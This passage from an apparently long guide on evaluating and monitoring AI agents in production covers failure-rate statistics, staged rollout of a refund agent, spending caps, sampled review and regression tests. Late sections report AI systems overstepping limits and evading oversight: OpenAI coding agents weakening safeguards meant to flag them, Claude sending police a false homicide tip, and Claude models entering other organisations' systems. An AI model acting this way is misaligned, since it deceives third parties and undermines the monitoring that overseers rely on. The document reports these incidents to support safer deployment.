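Articles about the gap between tests and production often cite a far more dramatic number. Chaney's 2026 article states, without giving a source, that nearly 95% of AI pilots fail to reach production. The number appears to come from *The GenAI Divide*, published by MIT NANDA, a project that develops infrastructure for AI agents. According to Virtualization Review (2025), MIT NANDA's researchers reviewed more than 300 public AI projects, held 52 interviews and collected 153 survey responses in the first half of 2025.

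The report covers AI tools that companies build or buy for a specific job. Of the organisations studied, 60% had evaluated such tools, 20% had run a pilot and 5% had put one into production. Since 80% never ran a pilot, the 5% that reached production are a quarter of those that did.

The report itself calls the 95% a failure rate, so the confusion began before the press coverage. Fortune (2025) then spread the confusion in an article stating that about 5% of pilots achieve rapid revenue growth. Three days later, after technology shares had fallen, another Fortune article (2025) pointed out that investors had read too much into the research.

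The study also defined success strictly. Someone at the company had to report a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit. As Rob Wiblin of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours points out, a tool that worked properly but only broke even would count as a failure. People in the study rated resistance to new tools as the most common obstacle, followed by concerns about model quality.

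Wiblin also notes that the 5% seems to rest on the 52 interviews, which would make it two or three companies. If it was three, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 16%. The report describes its figures as only "directionally accurate". It recommends agent software as the remedy, and its authors were developing such software.

Two other figures circulate in the same way. Gartner (2025), a research and advisory company, predicted that companies would cancel over 40% of their agent projects by the end of 2027 because of cost, unclear value or poor risk control. The announcement also cites a poll of 3,412 webinar attendees, but the poll asked how much their organisations had invested. The claim that 80% of AI projects fail is usually attributed to RAND, a US research organisation. RAND's report introduces the figure with "By some estimates", according to *AI Apocalypse*, an article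 about the report. ITPro reports that RAND's own research consisted of interviews with 65 specialists about why projects fail.

| Popular figure | What it is | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| 95% of AI pilots fail | Share of organisations without a successful custom AI tool, most of which never ran a pilot | Apparently 52 interviews |
| Over 40% of agent projects will be cancelled | A forecast for the end of 2027 | Gartner's judgment |
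| 80% of AI projects fail | Other people's estimates, which RAND repeated | Not RAND's 65 interviews, which were about causes |

Larger surveys give less extreme results. In Deloitte's *State of AI in the Enterprise* (2026), a survey of more than 3,200 business and technology leaders, 25% said their organisation had moved at least 40% of its AI experiments into production. ISG's *State of Enterprise AI Adoption* (2025) found that 31% of the AI uses it studied had reached full production, twice the share of the year before. Both companies sell advice on adopting AI, and both figures cover AI in general, not just agents. The figures also count deployments, and a company may deploy an agent that makes many mistakes or drop one that works well but costs too much.

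None of these figures compares an agent's evaluation score with its success in use. Studies that measure part of that gap report smaller numbers and cover narrower questions. For example, one found a 14-point difference between results with the most favourable simulated customers and results with real people, and another found that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that passed tests. These studies show that the gap exists for particular agents and tasks, but their results can't be combined into a general failure rate.

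### More code but fewer extra releases

Even when an agent's work is good, a large gain on one task may lead to a much smaller gain in finished products. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured this in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, using data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers to compare those who began using AI tools with similar developers who had not. Autocomplete raised the number of commits by 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the increase to 140%, and adding agents that work on their own brought it to 180%.

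The gains shrank at each stage from coding to release. According to MIT Sloan, the 180% rise in coding activity led to only 50% more projects and 30% more software releases. IT Brew reports that agents that work alongside the developer increased lines of code by 741%, but pull requests by only 65% and releases by 20%.

Demirer and colleagues explain this by the work that still depends on people, such as deciding what to build and reviewing the result. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. This number describes how easily one can replace the other, and a value well below 1 means that more of one is of little use without more of the other. As an illustration, take the standard formula for combining two inputs with this elasticity, and give them equal weight:

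output = (0.5 × AI⁻³ + 0.5 × human⁻³)^(−1/3).

If AI input and human effort both start at 1 and AI input rises by 180%, to 2.8, output rises by only 24%. Even unlimited AI input would raise output by no more than 26% if human effort stayed the same.

The study doesn't show that the additional code was bad. Each release may also contain more than it used to, in which case counting releases understates the benefit. Developers who adopt AI tools may also differ from those who don't in ways that matching can't remove. But the study found a similar pattern in four app marketplaces, where the number of new apps rose moderately while total app use did not rise.

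## Checking agents in live use

When an agent serves real users, nobody has written down the right answer to each request in advance. Developers can still limit what the agent may do, have people check some of its work, and look for later signs that a task went wrong.

### How teams check agents after release

For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) asked people who build agents for real users how they check those agents. Between April and November 2025, they interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 practitioners, 86 of whom had an agent in production or in a pilot. Respondents could skip any question, so the number of answers varies by question.

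| Practice | Share | Who answered |
|---|---|---|
| People check the agent's work | 74% | 31 survey respondents |
| A model judge checks it | 52% | The same 31 |
| Rule-based code checks it | 42% | The same 31 |
| The agent runs at most ten steps before a person intervenes | 68% | 60 survey respondents |
| The team has no benchmark set | 75% | 20 interviewed teams |

According to the paper's abstract, 74% of respondents depend "primarily" on human evaluation, but they could choose several methods, so 74% is only the share who use it. About 12 of the 16 respondents who used a model judge also had people check the work. Even if the 31 respondents were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval around 74% would run from about 57% to 86%. The number who use model judges and the number who use rules differ by only three.

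The 15 teams without a benchmark set relied on user feedback, monitoring and A/B tests, which randomly assign users to two versions of a system and compare the results. Some teams worked in regulated fields without public data, where collecting and labelling examples took months. Others had clients who each used different tools, so no single set of tasks would fit them all.

The sample was not random. Pan and colleagues began with companies in their own professional network, and the teams they interviewed were mostly in the Americas. They advertised the survey mainly through events and courses related to agent development. They also studied agents that had reached users, so the results can't show whether teams whose agents failed had checked them less. They present the findings as qualitative evidence of how teams work, not as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

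The survey is also about a year old. Many of the interviewed teams used models such as Claude Opus 4.1 and o3, and teams with newer models may let their agents run longer. At the software company that He and colleagues followed until April 2026, human review was becoming less common while automated review spread.

### Releasing the refund agent in stages

Practitioners told Pan and colleagues that they released agents to their own employees first, because mistakes inside the company do less harm and someone is available to correct them. The shop could likewise let its staff use the refund agent before customers do. Suppose the shop receives 5,000 refund requests a week.

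| Stage | What the agent does | What the shop measures | What stops or reverses the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestions only | Proposes a refund, which staff issue, change or reject | How often the proposed item, amount and card are right | Too many wrong proposals |
| 5% of requests | Issues refunds itself, within limits | Refund records, reopened tickets and transfers to staff | One double payment, one refund without an identity check, or too many reopened tickets |
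| 25%, then 50%, then 95% | The same | The same, broken down by type of request and time of day | The same, or an unusual daily total |

In the first stage, staff who see the agent's proposal may accept it without much thought. The shop should therefore have them decide some requests before they see the proposal. If they decide 600 requests this way and the agent's proposal is wrong in 9, the agent's error rate is probably between 0.8% and 2.8%. A second person should look at each disagreement, since the first may have made the mistake.

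Developers can't see how the agent handles payments at this stage, because staff issue the refunds. A timeout can't cause the agent to pay twice until the second stage.

In the second stage, software should choose the 5% of requests at random. If staff chose them, they might keep the difficult ones for themselves, and the agent would look better than it is. The shop should also set its rollback rules before the release starts, when nobody yet has a reason to explain away a bad result.

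Some failures, such as a refund to a customer who failed the identity check, should stop the release after a single case. Others happen with human staff too, so the shop has to compare rates. Suppose customers reopen 4% of the tickets that staff handle. With 250 requests a week, an agent as good as the staff would have about 10 reopened tickets. If the shop rolls back at 17 or more, it would roll back such an agent by chance in about 2% of weeks. An agent with twice the staff's rate would trigger the rule in about 79% of weeks. A lower threshold would catch more bad agents but also stop more good ones.

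In a rollback, the shop sends new requests to staff or to the previous version of the agent. The shop needs enough staff to take the work back, which is easy at 250 requests a week but hard at 4,750. Some refunds will be in progress when the rollback begins, and a postcondition check on each can show whether the money has already gone out, so that staff don't pay it again. A rollback doesn't recover money that the agent has already paid.

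Wider use reveals rarer failures. After 250 refunds without a double payment, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2%, but after 5,000 the upper limit is about 0.06%. The shop could permanently leave 5% of requests with staff, so that it has a current staff rate to compare with the agent's. Otherwise, if a faulty batch of kettles led to more reopened tickets, the shop could mistake the rise for a fault in the agent.

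### Limits on actions and spending

Developers can limit the damage an agent might do by restricting what it can access or change. Pan and colleagues describe an agent that investigates faults in live systems but can only read data and write reports for engineers. Other agents work in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the system, and their changes must pass rule-based checks before reaching the real system. Another agent has only the permissions of the person it is working for.

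The refund agent's card refunds are hard to reverse because the shop would need to charge the customer again. The shop could hold each refund for an hour before sending it to the payment system, so it could cancel a mistaken refund before any money moves. But the delay helps only if some check runs during that hour, such as one that looks for two refunds on the same order.

Spending caps limit the damage from mistakes that no check catches. Anthropic's example refund evaluation caps a refund at $100. In live use, the same cap wouldn't stop an agent from paying $300 as three $100 refunds, so a shop also needs a cap for each order and each customer.

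A daily cap guards against faults that affect many orders at once. At 5% of requests, the agent handles about 36 refunds a day, or about $1,800 if the average refund is $50. The shop might then set the cap at $3,000. That would stop the agent if a fault doubled every payment, which would bring the total to $3,600, but not if a fault raised every payment by half, for a total of $2,700. On a busy day after a holiday, the cap might also block refunds that customers are owed, so someone has to be able to raise it.

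The payment software should enforce these caps, because a model may not follow a limit that appears only in its prompt. The software also has to reserve the amount before it pays. Otherwise, it could approve a $40 payment from each of two conversations against the same remaining $50, exceeding the cap by $30. The agent should not have permission to change the caps or the monitoring. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) notes that two of OpenAI's internal coding agents weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic behaviour.

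### When to pass a request to a person

The agent can stop and transfer a request when it reaches a limit or lacks information. For the shop, good reasons would include:

- The refund exceeds a cap.
- The customer has failed the identity check twice.
- The agent has asked which item is broken and still can't tell.
- A payment check returns "unknown" after the last permitted attempt.
- The customer disputes a decision or asks for a person.

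Code can enforce the first, second and fourth of these. The others depend on the model's reading of the conversation, so the shop should look for conversations where the agent should have transferred the customer but didn't.

As with approvals, the person who takes over should see the customer's own messages and the tool results, not just the agent's summary.

Developers need to watch for both rises and falls in the transfer rate. An agent that transferred every request would never issue a wrong refund, but it would be useless. If transfers fall suddenly, the agent may have improved, or it may have begun to guess. Transfers also take up reviewers' limited time. Suppose an agent handles 4,750 requests a week and transfers 10% of them. If a prompt change raises that to 15%, staff get about 240 more cases a week, and customers wait longer even though the agent has made no wrong payments.

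### Monitoring without a known right answer

The shop can use four kinds of evidence about refunds whose right answer it doesn't know. Each tends to miss particular mistakes.

Delayed signals, which arrive after the agent has finished, include reopened tickets, complaints, disputed payments and the contents of returned parcels. If the agent refunds a kettle and a toaster arrives, either the agent or the customer made a mistake. Some teams get no faster signal. One that Pan and colleagues interviewed, whose agent prepares insurance approvals, learns of errors only through later financial losses or delays for patients.

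Complaints are biased towards mistakes that hurt the customer. Suppose a shop's agent refunds five customers too little and five too much. Four of the first group might complain and none of the second. The shop would then see four errors instead of ten, and might conclude that its agent is too strict. To find the overpayments, the shop has to compare refunds with orders itself.

Transcript review finds mistakes that nobody complains about. The shop can use a false-success classifier or a model judge to choose the most suspicious conversations for staff to read. But flagged conversations don't represent the rest. Two of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed therefore add a random sample. A model judge rates its confidence in each response, and experts check the low-confidence responses and a random share of the others.

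The shop has to weight the two samples before calculating an error rate. Suppose it flags 500 of 5,000 refunds, and staff read all 500 and find 60 wrong. They also read a random 150 of the other 4,500 and find 3 wrong.

| Group | Refunds | Read by staff | Found wrong | Estimated wrong in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 500 | 500 | 60 | 60 |
| Not flagged | 4,500 | 150 | 3 | 90 |
| All | 5,000 | 650 | 63 | 150 |

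The estimated error rate is 150 in 5,000, or 3%. Dividing 63 by the 650 that staff read would give 9.7%, which is too high because so many of those refunds were flagged. Counting only the flagged errors would give 1.2%, which is too low. The estimate is rough because the random sample contained only three errors, and the overall rate could be anywhere between about 1.8% and 6.3%. A sample of 150 would also usually miss a fault that affects one refund in a thousand, however serious it is.

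An A/B test avoids some of these problems because it assigns customers to versions at random. If one version has fewer reopened tickets and the test is large enough, the version is probably the cause. The test doesn't show that either version is right, though, and the wrong behaviour may improve the chosen measure. An agent that refunds the whole order whenever a customer complains will have very few reopened tickets, so the shop should also compare the total refunded.

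A/B tests also need many customers. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in reopened tickets from 4% to 5%, the shop would need about 6,700 requests for each version. If it splits its 5,000 requests a week equally, collecting enough will take nearly three weeks, and then it has to wait to see whether customers reopen the last tickets. The versions can also affect each other. If one transfers more requests to staff, customers using either version will wait longer for a person.

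User feedback, such as a rating at the end of the chat, is quick and easy to collect, but the customers who leave ratings may be unusually pleased or annoyed. Like the participants in the study by Zhou and colleagues, they also judge mainly by the conversation. Their ratings are therefore better evidence of whether the agent was clear and polite than of whether it refunded the right item.

### OpenAI's estimates of success at real work

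OpenAI has tried to measure how often agents succeed at work its researchers give them, instead of at tasks written for a test. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, covers tasks that agents completed without human intervention. The length of a task is the estimated time a person would need. EconoTimes gives these figures:

| Work given to agents | Period | Completed without intervention |
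|---|---|---|
| Tasks of two to four hours | March | 23% |
| Tasks of two to four hours | October | 46% |
| Tasks of four to eight hours | March | 13% |
| Tasks of four to eight hours | October | 35% |
| Monitoring training runs for problems | August 1 to October 18 | 79% |
| Writing code that runs and serves models | August 1 to October 18 | 25% |

The last two rows show why one average isn't enough to decide where to use an agent. A team could reasonably give an agent the first kind of work and check the exceptions, but should expect a person to step in most of the time on the second.

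The figures depend on how OpenAI decided that a task had succeeded. Another OpenAI report, *Research acceleration* (2026), described the earlier method in September. An AI agent, called an "agentic classifier", judged the sessions. OpenAI counted only tasks whose actual outcome it could find, and left out those where the classifier was uncertain. The November comparison used an updated method, so this description may not fit the newer figures exactly.

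Leaving out uncertain cases can move a success rate in either direction. Suppose 20 of 100 tasks are uncertain and 40 of the other 80 succeeded. The reported rate would be 50%, but the real rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%. Tasks with a clear outcome may also be easier than the rest, since an agent can test its own work on them. Classifiers also make mistakes, and the September report doesn't give false accept or false reject rates for the one it describes.

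Over the six months before September, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. Counting every success would therefore give a figure more than twice as high as counting only the tasks that agents completed alone.

The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) points out that the rise from March to October may reflect researchers getting better at choosing what to delegate, as well as improvement in the agents. For example, suppose an agent succeeds at 60% of routine tasks and 10% of unusual ones. Its overall success rate is 35% on an even mix, but 50% if researchers learn to give it 80% routine tasks. The shop would see the same effect if it started sending its complicated returns to staff. To separate the two causes, it could rerun a fixed set of old requests with each version of the agent.

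The figures are also not comparable with other companies' measures. Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August. According to The Rundown AI, "leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and Claude produced some of the ratings.

### Finding failures late

Monitoring can detect an agent's mistakes too late. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes cases in which Claude acted on real websites when it should not have. During one automated test, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder.

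Claude sent Philadelphia police a false homicide tip on July 18, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic told the police 81 days later, on October 7, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*, cites a TechCrunch report that Anthropic discovered the tip more than two months after the model sent it. If so, Anthropic took most of the 81 days to discover the tip and at most 19 to notify the police.

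The harm was small, because the police system flagged the tip as spam and nobody investigated it. Even so, the police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports. Anthropic has turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

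A search can also miss a failure because it doesn't cover the right records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) concerns Claude models that gained access to other organisations' systems during evaluations. The company first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but missed a set of transcripts of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic came across that set in August while preparing records for METR, and found a fourth incident from January in it. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This search found no other incidents as serious.

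The shop's list of runs may be incomplete even if the shop believes otherwise, so every day it could match every refund in the payment provider's record to an agent conversation or a member of staff. A refund that matches neither might come from a test agent that someone connected to the live payment system by mistake. The shop should also record how long it took to find each wrong refund. A fault that causes three wrong refunds a day would cause about 240 in 81 days, but only three if the shop found it the next morning.

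### Turning a failure into a regression test

After the shop corrects a failure, it can make sure that later versions of the agent don't repeat it. Anthropic recommends turning failures that users report into test cases, starting with those that affect users most. For example, the live agent might make the mistake described earlier, in which a customer writes that "it" won't heat up, and the agent reads a courier's note about a dented box and refunds the toaster. The shop could then turn that failure into a test case.

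1. The shop saves the transcript and the order record as they were when the conversation began, and removes the customer's personal details.
2. It recreates the order in the test database, including the courier's note. Without the note, the test might not reproduce the mistake.
3. It writes down the right result. The agent should ask which item is broken, the simulated customer should answer "the kettle", and the database should then contain one new refund of $40.
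4. It runs the old agent on the task several times to confirm that the test catches the mistake. If the agent chooses the toaster in 30% of trials, one trial would pass 70% of the time, but ten would all pass only about 3% of the time.
5. It runs a reference solution to confirm that a correct agent can pass.
6. It changes the agent, repeats the trials and adds the task to the set it runs before every release.

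A test like this can lead developers to make the agent ask when it doesn't need to. An agent that asks every customer which item is broken would pass, but it would annoy customers who have already said. Anthropic therefore advises testing both cases where a behaviour should occur and cases where it shouldn't. The shop could add a test with the same order note, but where the customer names the kettle in the first message. The agent should then refund it without asking. The shop should also vary the wording and the products, so that the agent can't pass just because its prompt mentions kettles.

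Anthropic distinguishes these regression tests from capability tests, which contain tasks the agent still often fails. A capability test should start with a low pass rate, whereas a regression test should stay close to 100%. Once the agent passes a capability task reliably, the developer can move that task to the regression set.

An agent can fail one task in a large regression set even if it hasn't become worse. If it has a 99% chance of passing each of 100 independent tasks, it will pass all of them in only 37% of runs. The shop should repeat a failed task several times with both the old and the new version before deciding whether the new one is worse. For a rule such as the identity check, though, it should investigate even one failure.

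The shop has to rerun the whole test set when it switches to a new model, even if it has changed nothing else. Pan and colleagues found that teams' prompts, harnesses and evaluations become tied to the behaviour of a particular model, and that a newer model can break an agent that worked. One team had to keep older models running alongside the new ones for this reason. With a new model, an agent might send two tool calls at once instead of one, or stop asking for confirmation because the model responds differently to the same instruction.

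The average score can hide such a change. Suppose the old model passes 94 of 100 tasks and the new one passes 96. The new model may have solved all six tasks that the old one failed, but failed four that the old one handled reliably. The shop has to look at those four before it switches. If one involves double payments, the higher average does not justify switching.

Anthropic says teams with good evaluations can adopt a new model in days, while others face weeks of testing. The shop can make this easier by naming an exact model version in its software, if the provider allows it, so the model doesn't change without notice. It should also run the regression set on a schedule, since a tool or website can change while the model stays the same. After a new model passes, the shop should send it only a small share of requests at first, because the regression set contains only mistakes the shop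 already knows about.
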